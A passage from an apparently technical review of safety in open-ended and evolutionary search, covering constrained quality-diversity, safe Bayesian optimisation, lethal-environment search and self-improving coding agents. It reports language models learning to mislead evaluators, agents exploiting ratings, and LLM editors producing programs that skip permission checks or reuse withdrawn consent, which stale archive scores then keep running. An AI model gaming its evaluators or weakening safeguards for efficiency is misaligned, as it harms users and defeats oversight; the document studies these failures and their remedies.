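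Later work in games has extended the approach. *Procedural Content Generation through Quality Diversity* (Gravina, Khalifa and colleagues, 2019) describes a constrained form of MAP-Elites in which each cell of the archive holds two groups. Permitted candidates compete on fitness, and forbidden ones compete on how close they are to being permitted. *Generating Angry Birds like levels with domino effects* (2020) reports that constrained novelty search produced more varied levels than the team's previous generator, and that the levels still met both playability requirements.

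### Criteria that two populations set for each other

Brant and Stanley (2017), in *Minimal Criterion Coevolution*, evolved mazes together with the agents that had to solve them. An agent could reproduce if it solved at least one maze, and a maze could reproduce if at least one agent solved it. The search used no novelty score, archive of past behaviour or measure of how much two candidates differed. A single run still produced a broad range of increasingly complex mazes and agents that solved them. The minimal criterion therefore didn't prevent variety, but this result alone doesn't show how much variety a looser or stricter criterion would have allowed. Soros, Cheney and Stanley (2016) study the effect of strictness in *How The Strictness Of The Minimal Criterion Impacts Open Ended Evolution*.

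Sheth and colleagues suggest building safety constraints into searches of this kind. For example, an agent might be allowed to reproduce only if it solved a maze without touching a wall. But the population could satisfy that rule by evolving mazes with wide corridors instead of careful agents. Every agent would pass, but some would touch the walls in narrow corridors outside the search. A fixed set of test mazes would expose this, but somebody would have to choose mazes that resemble the places where the agents will work.

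### Filling some niches and leaving others empty

A quality-diversity archive sorts candidates into niches, and a designer may want to fill some niches and leave others empty. Ecoffet and colleagues proposed a benchmark for this, which they call selective discovery. It uses an earlier system in which MAP-Elites evolved pictures. According to Gravina and colleagues, a neural network trained on photographs sorts each picture into one of 1,000 classes, and the goal is to raise the network's confidence in the best picture for each class.

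In the benchmark, the search receives a list of desirable classes and a list of undesirable ones. It has to find pictures that score above a high threshold in every desirable class without ever discovering a high-scoring picture in an undesirable one. The designer controls which pictures become parents. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest using how the classes relate in meaning to steer the search. They also propose a simpler version for novelty search, in which the search has to find as many new behaviours as possible without testing a robot controller that crashes into a wall. They reported no results for either proposal.

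Unlike the discarding method, the picture benchmark forbids only strong candidates in the undesirable niches, so a weak candidate can still be an ancestor of something good. The robot at setting 3 could stay if breaking one vase counted as a weak violation.

"Without ever" is a demanding standard because the search learns a picture's score only after creating it. If one candidate in 10,000 is a strong example of a forbidden class, a search that tests 10,000 candidates has only a 37% chance of avoiding them all. To raise that chance to 95%, the rate would have to fall to about one in 200,000. The search would need to predict which parents are likely to produce forbidden pictures before it had produced any. A good result on pictures would show that such prediction is possible when the classes are familiar, but it would be weaker evidence about open-ended search in general, where nobody can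 list the undesirable niches in advance.

### People as judges, and models of people

Harms that nobody has listed may still be obvious to a person who sees them. In interactive evolution, people choose the parents, as they do on Picbreeder, a website for breeding pictures. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest that people could also change the incentives during a run or stop an agent that is about to cause harm. They mention early experiments combining interactive evolution with novelty search, in which human input made the search more efficient. They recommend studying whether it also makes the results safer.

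When people judge the candidates, their attention limits the size of the search. One run of the map experiment produced about 10,000 candidates. At five seconds each, a person would need nearly 14 hours to view them all, and would probably judge the last ones less carefully than the first. The constrained search for maps came out of Sentient Sketchbook, a design tool that avoids most of this work. The designer draws a map, the program searches for playable alternatives, and the designer sees only a few suggestions. The constraint covers what a program can check and leaves matters of taste to the designer.

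Sheth and colleagues propose a similar division of labour for safety, in which a monitor that takes little compute screens every candidate and sends doubtful ones to a more capable judge. If the monitor sent on 2% of 10,000 candidates, a person could look at each for five seconds and finish in about 17 minutes. But the person would not see any dangerous candidates that the monitor had cleared.

Another option is to train a model to imitate human judgement. Reinforcement learning already uses models of human preferences, and Ecoffet and colleagues suggest using them to guide open-ended search. Others have proposed models of interestingness, which estimate whether a person would find a result both novel and worthwhile. Sheth and colleagues warn that such a model may not match human values, so the search may produce results that are new but misleading or repetitive. They also cite research in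 which language models trained on human feedback learned to mislead the people who evaluated them.

Recent experiments suggest that this problem arises in practice. Programs in Georgiev and colleagues' guessing game exploited a language model's answers, and agents in Shao and colleagues' refund cases exploited customers' ratings. However, neither experiment tested a model of interestingness.

Novelty search could make a judge's mistakes worse. Suppose the judge is a model that rejects nearly every robot that stops among the vases, but wrongly approves the one at 9 metres. The rejections leave that part of the corridor almost empty, so the robot gets its novelty score of 3.5 and becomes the preferred parent. The better the model is at rejecting similar robots, the more novel its rare mistakes look. Storing rejected robots in the archive would lower the wrongly approved robot's score, but it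 would also make permitted robots near the boundary look less novel.

### Whether creativity can be controlled

Ecoffet and colleagues compare two societies trying to develop the same technology. In one, scientists study whatever interests them and share everything, including discoveries that could help someone build a biological weapon. In the other, a central agency decides what scientists work on and restricts what they tell each other, and progress suffers. It is unclear how to design something in between that keeps most of the benefits and little of the risk. Ecoffet and colleagues think open-ended searches may still show higher-level regularities that a designer could use.

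To find out, they suggest training a controller that receives an exact statement of what the experimenter wants and sets the incentives of an open-ended search to produce it. If the controller couldn't steer the search even with an exact goal, better descriptions of what people want would help little. The experiment wouldn't solve the problem of writing those descriptions.

They also question how much control is desirable. Although evolution rewarded only survival and reproduction, people came to value justice and love for their own sake. An AI agent that outgrew the incentives of its search might similarly turn out better than its designers knew how to specify. The argument best supports not treating every departure from the incentives as a failure. It gives no reason to expect most departures to be good, because it relies on one species judging its own values.

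Sheth and colleagues favour constraints and propose three kinds. One restricts the search to candidates within a small distance ε of known safe behaviour. Its effect depends on whether the set of known safe behaviours grows. If each approved candidate joins the set, a search that may change 5% of a map at each step can replace the whole map in 20 steps. If the set stays fixed, the search can't go further than ε from where it began and eventually runs out of new things to find. In the walking robot example, an ε of one setting would never let the search get past the vases. An ε of four would let it jump from setting 2 to setting 6, but also to settings 3, 4 and 5.

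Another proposal is to limit how complex candidates may become or how much they may change at a time. This would help human overseers understand them, but simple candidates and small changes can also cause harm. Tierra's first parasite was simpler than its ancestor and arose from a single flipped bit, so neither limit would have excluded it.

Sheth and colleagues also recommend fixed rules that apply in every situation, but they accept that rules can't cover everything. For example, Ray's ban on overwriting other programs worked, but parasites still exploited other programs without breaking it.

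Other researchers expect cooperation to emerge when many agents interact, which would reduce the need for control from above. Sheth and colleagues reply that coordination is not the same as safety, and that good results in a controlled setting may not last. Tierra partly supports both sides, because its social programs took over but cheaters then exploited them. Ecoffet and colleagues consider the evolution of cooperation worth studying because it might reveal which conditions produce friendly behaviour.

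Sceptics doubt that constraints on open-ended systems can hold, or think that any constraint strict enough to work would remove what makes the systems useful. Sheth and colleagues answer that they are calling only for safety analysis before deployment, not for broad limits on development. That is a reasonable answer to the worry about usefulness, but it doesn't show that the constraints would hold. The map experiments can't show this either, because the maps had no way to affect the program that checked them.

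### The claim of a three-way trade-off

Sheth and colleagues describe safety, speed and novelty as an "impossible triangle", where speed is how fast a system produces new things and novelty is how original those things are. They claim that a system can't maximise all three at once. They also make the stronger claim that "improving performance along any two dimensions necessarily degrades the third".

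They assert that the trade-off follows from the nature of open-ended exploration, but they neither derive it from their definitions of novelty and learnability nor measure it. Their one example is OpenClaw, which reportedly gained more than 300,000 users within 60 days of its launch, while its registry of add-ons grew to over 5,400. The 512 vulnerabilities reported there come to about one for every 11 add-ons, but without a figure for a registry that grew more slowly, this ratio can't show that growth made the add-ons less safe. The number of users also doesn't measure originality.

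The stronger claim is false as a general rule. Suppose each trial takes 100 seconds and 30% of candidates are forbidden. The search then produces about 25 permitted candidates an hour. If a one-second check catches every forbidden candidate before its trial, the average time per candidate falls to 1 + 0.7 × 100 = 71 seconds, and the search produces about 35 permitted candidates an hour. This makes the search safer and faster, and the permitted candidates are as original as before. In general, a check that takes c seconds and rejects a share q of candidates saves time if c < qT, where T is the length of a trial in seconds. Here, any check shorter than 30 seconds saves time. If a person instead had to spend an hour reviewing each candidate, the search would slow down. The calculation assumes that the rejected candidates would not have been useful ancestors, which was untrue of the walking robot.

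In the map experiments, playability can stand in for safety. On medium maps, rewarding novelty in separate groups produced about 40 times as many playable maps as the unconstrained search, with more variety among them, from the same number of candidates. This doesn't necessarily contradict Sheth and colleagues, because the unconstrained search may have had more variety if we include the unplayable maps. On small maps, discarding left twice as many playable maps as separate groups did, but their diversity was lower (0.40 versus 0.52). The difference in diversity was smaller when each new map came from a single parent (0.58 versus 0.61).

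Novelty can also improve safety. Researchers use open-ended search to generate attacks on AI systems, and more varied attacks can reveal more weaknesses before anyone exploits them. Sheth and colleagues agree that this is an important benefit but add that it doesn't make the search itself safe. They want developers to decide openly how much novelty to allow in each application, with more freedom in art and games than in drug discovery. That advice doesn't depend on the triangle being impossible, but developers would need measurements from their own systems to know what they would lose with each restriction.

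## Searches in which every harmful trial is a loss

The map experiments could test forbidden candidates freely, but a search that runs on real equipment, animals or patients can't, because a bad candidate does its damage during the trial, before the program can reject it. For example, *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2018) describes a search for electrical spinal cord stimulation settings that would help tetraplegic patients grip. Bad settings are often painful and can set back rehabilitation.

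### A limit on unsafe trials

Kim, Allmendinger and López-Ibáñez (2022), in *Are Evolutionary Algorithms Safe Optimizers?*, define a safe optimisation problem. The search tries to maximise a score f(x), which it observes with some random noise as y(x), and a trial is safe only if

y(x) ≥ h.

The number h is the safety threshold. In this simple version, one measurement serves as both score and safety check. For example, a drone might be scored on how closely it follows its path, and crash if it strays too far. The designer also supplies some starting candidates known to be safe, and a safety budget, which is the number of unsafe trials the search may make. The budget might be zero when the trials are on patients, or the number of spare robots in a laboratory. The search ends when it has used up its trials or its safety budget.

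An ordinary constraint has no such budget, so a search may violate it thousands of times as long as the final candidate satisfies it. With a safety budget of zero, a search for playable maps would have ended at its first unplayable one. Kim and colleagues add that users may prefer a method that makes fewer unsafe trials, even if it finds a worse candidate.

### Judging a candidate before testing it

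Violation avoidance, which dates from 2009, can be added to any evolutionary search. The program creates an offspring in the usual way, then finds the nearest candidate it has already tested. If that candidate was unsafe, the program discards the offspring and creates another.

Suppose candidates lie along a line, and the program has found that the candidate at 2 is safe and the one at 6 is unsafe. It would test an offspring at 3 but redraw one at 5. If the danger begins at 2.8, testing the offspring at 3 does damage. After that, the program redraws any offspring between 2.5 and 6, because the nearest tested candidate is now unsafe.

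The method therefore learns which candidates are unsafe only by testing some of them. All the starting candidates are safe, so until the first unsafe trial every neighbour is safe and the program never redraws a candidate. With a safety budget of zero, that first unsafe trial ends the search, so violation avoidance gives no protection.

SafeOpt, a machine-learning method from 2015, tests only points that it can infer to be safe. It begins by fitting a Gaussian process to the results so far. This is a statistical model that predicts the score at every point and gives a range of uncertainty around each prediction. SafeOpt also needs a number L, called the Lipschitz constant, which is the most the score can change per unit of distance. It counts an untested point x as safe if some point xₛ already in the safe set satisfies

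l(xₛ) − L · d(xₛ, x) ≥ h,

where l(xₛ) is the lower end of the predicted range at xₛ and d is the distance between the points. From the safe set, SafeOpt picks out points that could be the best and points that could enlarge the set. It tests whichever of these has the widest range of uncertainty, updates the model and repeats the process.

Suppose a known point has a lower bound of 5, the threshold is 1 and L is 2. Then 5 − 2d ≥ 1 for every distance d up to 2, so every point within distance 2 counts as safe. If SafeOpt then tests a point at distance 2 and finds a lower bound of 4 there, every point within (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5 of it also counts as safe, and the safe set reaches 3.5 from the original point in that direction.

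The inference depends on choosing L well. If the score can actually change by 3 per unit, it could be as low as 5 − 6 = −1 at distance 2, well below the threshold. If the designer cautiously sets L to 8, the safe distance shrinks to 0.5 and the search may hardly move. Experiments in *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* (2022) showed that exploration can suffer when L is too low or too high.

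*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) points out that some popular variants don't use L to compute the safe set. One of them, from a 2015 paper on four-rotor drones, *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, counts a point as safe if the model's lower bound there is at least h, so it relies entirely on the statistical model. Kim and colleagues set the lower bound two standard deviations below the prediction and note that this roughly fixes the chance of error per trial, not for the whole search. If errors are normal and independent, each bound is too high about 2.3% of the time, and the chance that at least one of 100 is too high is about 90%. Many of those errors would be harmless, because the true score would still be above h.

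### The 2022 benchmark

Kim and colleagues compared an evolutionary search with and without violation avoidance, SafeOpt, and three variants of SafeOpt. Each method ran 20 times per setting, with 100 trials per run, starting from 2 or 10 safe points. The tests used two artificial functions of two variables. One has a single peak, and only the best 5% of the area, a circle of radius about 1.3 around the peak, was safe. The other, the Styblinski-Tang function, has four peaks. With a low threshold, three of the peaks lay in one connected safe region, and with a higher threshold, unsafe regions separated all four.

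When unsafe trials were unlimited, the evolutionary searches explored more widely. Starting from points around two of the four peaks, they moved between both and could go on to find the highest. At the higher threshold, they found significantly better points than the SafeOpt family. They also made more unsafe trials than every method in that family except modified Safe-UCB, which made a great many. Adding violation avoidance usually made a search only slightly safer.

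The ranking changed when the team allowed no unsafe trials. On the four-peak function, violation avoidance did far worse than before, because most runs ended early. The two variants that don't use L did best there. On the single-peak function, only the two methods that use L reached the peak efficiently, but the team gave them a value that a real user wouldn't have, the steepest slope calculated from the function itself.

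Even a correct L can restrict the search too much. The four-peak function is far steeper at the edges of the search area than on its peaks, and at one corner it falls by about 240 per unit of distance. If L is 240, a point that scores 30 above the threshold lets the search treat only points within about 0.13 of it as safe. SafeOpt hardly improved on its starting points for this function.

No method escaped when all its starting points lay around a single isolated peak. The walking robot that breaks vases at middle speeds poses the same problem. A large enough jump in speed would reach the safe high speeds, but nothing learned at low speeds shows which higher speeds are safe.

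The evolutionary searches made more unsafe trials with 10 starting points than with 2, while most of the SafeOpt family made fewer. Kim and colleagues also set the population size equal to the number of starting points, so this doesn't show that knowing more safe points makes evolutionary search more dangerous. They conclude that evolutionary algorithms aren't safe optimisers in general but could become safe with better screening. They tested only two functions, each of two variables, which is a narrow basis for both claims.

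### When each failure shrinks the population

Allmendinger and Knowles (2011), in *Evolutionary Search in Lethal Environments*, studied searches in which failures destroy irreplaceable equipment. They imagine engineers evolving control software for robotic capsules that patients will swallow. The engineers send each new program by radio to a prototype capsule. If the program wrecks the capsule, they have one fewer for the rest of the search.

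If a share p of trials is lethal and the search starts with N capsules, the expected number left after g generations is N(1 − p)ᵍ. With 30 capsules and a loss rate of 1%, about 4 remain on average after 200 generations. At 5%, the expected number falls below one after about 66 generations.

Allmendinger and Knowles simulated this with a population of 30 candidates, each a string of 50 bits, for up to 200 generations. A candidate was lethal if it scored below the 250th best of 1,000 random strings, so about three quarters of random candidates would have destroyed a capsule. The searches started from the 30 best of those 1,000 strings. On the most rugged problems, flipping one bit can change the score greatly, and lethal candidates were often close to excellent ones. A fairly conventional evolutionary search lost its whole population on these problems after about 25 generations on average.

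The searches did best when they took fewer risks by keeping the best candidates, selecting strongly, making small mutations and rarely or never combining two parents. This is nearly the opposite of novelty search. Allmendinger and Knowles didn't try to eliminate losses. They argue that if any untested design might be lethal, a search restricted to designs known to be safe can't try anything new. SafeOpt can try new designs only because it assumes that a design close to a safe one is also safe.

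### A walking robot that picks its next trial

A quality-diversity search often needs millions of trials because it has to fill a whole archive. Lim, Reichenbach and Cully (2022), in *Learning to Walk Autonomously via Reset-Free Quality-Diversity*, tried to make such a search practical for a six-legged robot that learns to walk in every direction. Normally a person would have to carry the robot back to its starting position after each trial, but their method lets it continue from wherever it stops.

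The program uses earlier trials to train a model that predicts how the robot will move. It then evolves new gaits in the model and lists the promising ones. Before each real trial, it rules out any gait that the model predicts would take the robot from its current position into danger. In the main test, the gait also had to move the robot roughly towards the middle of the safe area. The program tries the most novel of the remaining gaits. If the robot still leaves the safe area, the program stops exploring and uses whichever tested gait is most likely to bring the robot back.

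Each run of the main test had 10,000 trials and a safe circle with a radius of 2 metres. The other methods chose gaits without using the robot's position. Whenever a robot went more than 50 centimetres outside the circle, the team reset it to the start. The table gives averages over 10 runs.

| Method | Resets | Steps outside the circle | Recovery steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary quality-diversity search | 54.0 | 908.0 | – |
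| With the predictive model | 114.0 | 1,039.5 | – |
| With the model and safe selection | 0.0 | 1.0 | 3.5 |

The search became safer because the model's predictions were used to choose where the robot went; adding the model alone didn't make it safer. This didn't reduce performance, as the safe version filled slightly more of its archive than the version with the model alone. Variety also helped with safety, because a robot that can walk in many directions usually has a gait that leads back to the middle. When the team made the search inside the model pursue one objective, the robot learned fewer gaits and needed more recoveries.

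The experiments were simulated, and Lim and colleagues left learning on a real robot to future work. The program received the locations of the dangerous areas in advance, and the only dangers were entering one of these areas or hitting an obstacle. It also began with random gaits, before it had a trained model to screen them.

### Methods since 2022

More recent evolutionary methods borrow SafeOpt's slope rule but estimate L during the search. *CMA-ES for Safe Optimization* (Uchida, Hamano and colleagues, 2024) adapts a widely used algorithm that draws candidates from a bell-shaped distribution and shifts the distribution towards the better ones. The adapted version fits a Gaussian process to recent trials and sets L to the steepest slope that the fitted process predicts. If a candidate falls outside the safe region, the program moves it back to the edge instead of redrawing it. After an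 unsafe trial, the program raises L.

In short tests with five variables, more than 75% of runs made no unsafe trials. With 20 variables, the method made some early unsafe trials on two of the four functions, probably because the model had too little data. Violation avoidance again did little to reduce unsafe trials. The safer search was often slower and needed almost twice as many trials on one 20-variable function.

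In *Adaptive Stochastic Natural Gradient Method for Safe Optimization on Binary Space*, Uchida, Hamano and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to bit strings. They measure distance by the number of positions at which two strings differ. If a string is 6 units above the safety limit and one flip can change safety by at most 2, every string within three flips is safe. In tests with 10 to 50 bits, the method made no unsafe trials when the score and safety improved together. It also found the best safe string in almost every setting, including those where a higher score tended to reduce safety. In those harder settings, the two comparison methods, including violation avoidance, reached the limit of 100 unsafe trials.

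These tests suited the method unusually well because the safety measure counted the ones in part of the string, so flipping one bit could change it by at most 1. When the estimated slope is so steep that no untested string counts as safe, the method lowers the estimate until at least one tested string has neighbours that qualify. This lets the search continue, but it assumes the safety that the method was supposed to infer.

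### Harms without a measurement

All of these methods need someone to name a harm and measure it in every trial. In *Guided Safe Shooting*, Paolo, Gonzalez-Billandon and colleagues (2022) use a form of MAP-Elites to plan a machine's actions inside a learned model, and assume that an engineer supplies the formula for harm. They argue that this isn't a real limitation, because engineers often know the formula. That is reasonable for the temperature of a cooling system, but it doesn't help when the designer of an office robot never considered that it might break a vase.

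The same harm can be measured in different ways. *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026) concerns language models that lose their safety training as they evolve. It calls a model safe if its probability of refusing is at least some threshold for every prompt on a fixed list of harmful ones. But it defines a loss of safety as a fall of more than δ in the average probability of refusing across the list. If a model refuses each of 100 prompts with probability 0.99 and then never refuses one of them, the average falls by only about 0.01. With δ = 0.05, this wouldn't count as a loss of safety. Neither measure covers harmful prompts that aren't on the list.

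### When a small edit makes a large difference

The assumption that similar candidates are similarly safe is often reasonable for physical settings. For example, a slightly stronger current usually produces a slightly stronger muscle response. The assumption is much less reliable for the text of a program. Tierra's first parasite differed from its ancestor by one bit out of 400, so any method that measures distance in bits would have treated the two as similar.

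Suppose a program tidies a folder of 1,000 files, and the safety rule requires it to preserve at least 990. The current version preserves all 1,000. If changing one character can make the program delete every file, the true L is at least 1,000 files per character. The safe distance is then at most (1,000 − 990)/1,000 = 0.01 characters, so no edited program counts as safe and the search can't begin.

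Estimating L from experience would hide this problem. If the first 50 edits left every file intact, the estimated slope would be zero, and the method would put no limit on how far the search may go, even if the next edit would delete the folder. Uchida and colleagues recognised in 2024 that their method depends on L existing, and left safety measures with sudden jumps to future work.

Engineers could instead measure distance by what programs do, since two programs with very different text can behave identically. But they learn what a program does by running it, and running it is the step they wanted to screen. A model can predict the behaviour, as it did for the walking robot, if it has enough data on similar behaviour. *Safe Learning and Optimization Techniques* (2021) identifies classifiers as the other main way to judge untested points. A classifier might learn to recognise a command that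 deletes files wherever it appears in a program, but it needs examples of unsafe programs.

Another option is to keep the code fixed and evolve only its numerical settings, such as time limits or the size of a cache. Small changes to settings are more likely to have small effects than small changes to code, although a setting can have a sharp limit, such as the point at which a server runs out of memory.

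Engineers can also test programs on copies, which doctors can't do with patients. If the tidying program deletes a copied folder, nobody loses anything, so the safety rule becomes an ordinary constraint that the search may violate freely. Ray used a simulated computer for this purpose, and Zhang and colleagues ran their coding agents in isolated environments. This works only while the program can't reach anything outside the copy. The copy must also contain whatever the program could damage later, unlike the bare simulated worlds that Lehman describes.

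## Constraints that lapse when conditions change: program archives and re-testing

A test on a copy shows whether a program was safe under the copied conditions. A search normally stores the result in its archive and relies on it later. If the conditions change, the stored result can become wrong even though the program stays the same. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines why such failures persist and what ends them.

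### A stored permission

The main example is an agent that must check a user's permission before every protected action, such as opening a file. In the experiments, a full check takes 12 units, asking for the version number of the user's access token takes 1, and the action takes 1. Ten permitted actions therefore take the original program 10 × 13 = 130 units.

An evolved variant checks permission once, stores the result, and afterwards checks only whether the token's version number has changed. Its first action uses 14 units and the other nine use 2 each, for a total of 32. It passes every test because, at this stage, any change in permission also changes the version number.

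The service then introduces delegation, so a token's permission also depends on a grant held by someone else. If that grant ends, the token loses its permission but keeps its version number. The evolved program keeps using its stored answer, while the original program stays correct because it checks the current permission every time. Reusing the stored answer improves the evolved program's score but harms the file's owner, so this is a negative externality.

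### Passing, running and editing

Zhang and colleagues had language models edit small programs for four kinds of task: opening sessions, writing files inside a permitted folder, using approved tools and acting on a user's consent. They asked the models to make the code more efficient or clearer, but never asked them to weaken its checks. A program counted as unsafe if it took any unauthorised action. To count as fully correct, it also had to complete every permitted request, so it couldn't succeed by refusing everything.

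In each generation, the editor receives one program and writes two revisions. The system then has to decide which programs pass the tests, which one runs, and which one the editor revises next. Let w₍g−1₎ be the program running before generation g, and let A₍g₎ contain whichever of that program and its two revisions pass. Many of the experiments used this "keep" rule:

w₍g₎ = the best program in A₍g₎, if any program passes;
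w₍g₎ = w₍g−1₎, if none does.

The second line keeps the current program running even though it has failed its test. The line applies only when A₍g₎ is empty, and because the current program is one of the three under test, A₍g₎ can be empty only if that program has failed too. The line therefore never protects a working program from being replaced by a failed revision, although it appears to.

### Old scores in an archive

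In one experiment, three language models edited programs, producing 72 edit histories, and the researchers changed the permission rules after the fourth generation. Of the 24 programs then running in the histories edited by GPT-5.6 Sol, 22 were unsafe under the new rules. The programs edited by Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to miss permitted work instead. The programs edited by Qwen3 Coder stayed correct, as did every original program.

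The team then continued each history with an archive, using either stored results or current tests to choose which program to edit and which to run. The table shows how many of the 72 histories were running an unsafe program six generations later. The last column uses independently written tests, which combined events in ways the original tests didn't.

| Program to edit chosen by | Program to run chosen by | Unsafe, original tests | Unsafe, independent tests |
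|---|---|---|---|
| Old results | Old results | 22 | 23 |
| Current tests | Old results | 22 | 23 |
| Old results | Current tests | 0 | 2 |
| Current tests | Current tests | 0 | 0 |

Re-testing only the program to be edited gave the editor a safe starting point but left the unsafe program running. Re-testing the running program solved the problem on the original tests, even when the editor started from an unsafe program, but raised the number of tests per history by 23%. A search that tested and edited only the current program, without using the archive, was safe again within one generation, so the stored results had kept the failures going.

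The team repeated the experiment with working parts of two existing systems, OpenEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine. This produced 48 histories, in which the rules changed after eight edits. In half of the comparison, the search continued with its old scores. In the other half, the team refreshed the archive after 20 edits by running the current tests on every stored program and updating its score and the feedback for the editor.

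| After 60 edits, of 48 histories | Unsafe, original tests | Fully correct, original tests | Unsafe, independent tests | Fully correct, independent tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old scores | 22 | 7 | 25 | 6 |
| Refreshed scores | 0 | 48 | 3 | 43 |

Without refreshed scores, the same 22 unsafe programs still ranked first in their archives after 100 edits, although each archive also contained a correct program. In one history, a program from the third edit had scored 0.108 under the old tests and would have scored zero under the new ones. Correct programs from the ninth and thirteenth edits were already in the archive. Refreshing the scores moved the program from the thirteenth edit into first place before the editor had written any new code.

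The persistence follows partly from the design. If nobody re-tests a program, its old score can't fall, and it stays in first place until another program beats that score. Zhang and colleagues also supplied the rule that picked a program to run from the archive, so the result doesn't show that users of either system are running unsafe programs. A repair was always available, so re-testing alone would have been enough. All 22 failures came from GPT-5.6 Sol's histories, but failures also appeared with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a separate test with Casbin, a real program for enforcing access rules. In that test, old scores kept unsafe programs in 12 of 24 histories.

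Some archive searches already discard outdated scores. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes a search in which the evaluators evolve along with the agents they judge. Each stored result lists the evaluators that influenced it. When a better evaluator replaces an old one, the system erases the results that depended on the old one and re-scores earlier agents only when the search needs them. If each replacement comes after at least twice as many evaluations as the one before, a search with 1,000 evaluations needs at most 2,000 re-scorings, compared with about 500,000 if it re-scored everything after every evaluation.

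Iacob and colleagues were trying to improve performance, not safety. Their method gives an agent's saved outputs to the new evaluator. This would miss the stored permission, because the evolved program's saved actions were all authorised when it took them. To catch it, an engineer would have to run the program again under the new rules.

### When every proposal fails

A failure can also persist even when the rules stay the same. Zhang and colleagues collected 42 programs that had become unsafe during earlier searches and asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to each write two revisions of every program. Both revisions failed for 6 programs with GPT-5.6 Sol and for 8 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In all 14 cases, the keep rule left the unsafe program running, while a fallback rule that restored the original program ended the failure.

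The two rules are guaranteed to differ, because the keep rule runs a program that has failed and the other runs one known to be correct. The experiment measures how often this situation arises, which depended heavily on the model used as editor. In a larger set of 198 histories, the keep rule ran an unsafe program in 346 generations after full testing had begun, and 345 of those involved Qwen3 Coder. One program written by another model, Devstral 2, reduced the units used for routine work from 1,584 to 396 by reusing old consent. It failed the full tests from the fourth generation onwards but was still running in the twelfth.

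A fallback also needs a safe program to run, and the latest program that passed the old tests may not be safe under new rules. When the team changed the permission rules, 20 of the 72 such programs were unsafe and another 15 had other errors. Validated rollback avoids this by re-testing earlier programs and running one that passes now, or pausing if none does. The original program isn't always safe either. In another experiment, a new rule about receipts invalidated every program in the archive, including the original. The editor found a repair within one generation in 23 of 24 histories. In the remaining history it took two, and the keep rule ran an unsafe program for a generation while the pausing rule ran nothing.

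Rolling an agent back to an earlier version doesn't undo what the faulty version has already done. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) notes that some side effects are irreversible and recommends identifying the actions that cause them before a new version goes live, then controlling those actions more strictly. Traces of the faulty version may also remain in memories, summaries or other agents derived from it. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, therefore recommends tracking down these descendants and testing the system again after the rollback.

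### Which program to edit next

The editor can start from a program other than the one that is running. Zhang and colleagues used the same 42 unsafe programs to compare editing the current program with going back to edit the original. They used the full tests and the keep rule in both versions, and did not put the original program itself into service.

| Editor | Unsafe after six generations, editing the current program | Editing the original |
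|---|---|---|
| The three models that produced the failures | 14 of 42 | 1 of 42 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 of 42 | 0 of 42 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 of 42 | 0 of 42 |

Going back to the original helped most with Qwen3 Coder and made almost no difference to the final result with the two stronger models. Even those models sometimes took several generations to find a repair, and only the fallback rule kept a correct program running throughout.

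Unplayable maps were useful parents in the map experiments, but here weaker editors did better when they didn't start from a failed program. A system that separates editing from running can allow failed programs as parents or exclude them, whichever works better for its problem, because an unsafe parent does no harm if only programs that pass the current tests may run.

Repairs can also undo much of the saving. One faulty program asked for consent once and then carried out four requests, although the user had withdrawn consent after the second. The repaired program compared the time of the stored consent with the current state and correctly refused the last two requests. But every action changed that state, so the program had to ask again before each request, and its resource use rose from 16 units to 50.

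### Savings and the cost of testing

The team followed 288 sets of matched histories for 12 generations to find out how much useful optimisation remains under the safety rules. The searches in the first two rows used only some of the tests until the fourth generation.

| Method | Unsafe at the end, of 288 | Fully correct, of 288 | Average saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the current program | 65 | 193 | 60.9% |
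| Edit the original program | 10 | 269 | 47.9% |
| Block unauthorised actions as they happen | 0 | 253 | 47.9% |
| Validated rollback | 0 | 288 | 43.5% |
| Full tests from the start | 0 | 288 | 43.4% |

Some of the 60.9% saving came from skipping checks that the task required, so we can't treat the difference between it and the 43.4% saving as the amount lost by making the programs safe. Blocking unauthorised actions prevented harm but didn't repair the programs, so 35 of them still failed to do everything they should.

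The saving of over 43% also depends on what the evolved programs replaced. Half of the original programs contained redundant checks, which a competent programmer might have removed. In the experiment with OpenEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine, the median saving after a refresh was 47.9% compared with a redundant program, but only 16.6% compared with one that checked permission once per request.

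These savings exclude the cost of testing. When each new version handled only one batch of routine work, testing cost more than the evolved programs saved. With 100 batches per version, the total cost, including testing, was 35% below the original program's with validated rollback and 37% below it with full tests from the start. These figures imply that validated rollback breaks even at about eight batches per version and full testing at about six. The totals exclude the cost of running the language models that wrote the revisions.

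### Estimated risk over time

The threshold ε that Sheth and colleagues set for acceptable risk applies to an estimate made at time t,

R₍t₎(A) = E[h(A) | M₍t₎],

where h(A) is the harm done by a product A and M₍t₎ is what the observer has learned by then. Approval fails over time if there are products at two later times, t′ and then t*, for which

R₍t₎(A₍t′₎) ≤ ε and R₍t₎(A₍t*₎) > ε.

Both estimates use the observer's knowledge at time t, so only the product differs between them. This describes a search whose later products are more dangerous than the ones an overseer approved. The remedy is to test each new product before it runs.

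In the stored-permission example, the product stays the same but the conditions change, so we can make harm depend on the environment as well. Suppose one unauthorised action does 100 units of harm and ε is 1 unit per request. Under the old rules, a stored permission is never wrong, so the estimated risk is 0. If delegation makes 2% of stored permissions wrong, the same program's risk rises to 2, which exceeds ε. Testing only new products would miss this, so someone must also re-test the old ones.

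An approval can also lapse because the observer learns more. One program in the study stored a separate decision for each request but only one version number for all of them. After a change in permission, a fresh check of request A updated the shared number, which made the outdated decision for request B look current. The program passed the refreshed tests and failed only when an independent test mixed the two requests. Re-running the same tests would never have found this fault.

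The risks from repeated approvals can also add up to a large one. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026), which discusses robots that improve themselves, notes that limiting the risk in each round doesn't guarantee safety over a robot's lifetime, just as SafeOpt's limit on the chance of error in each trial didn't cover a whole search.

### Safeguards that overlap

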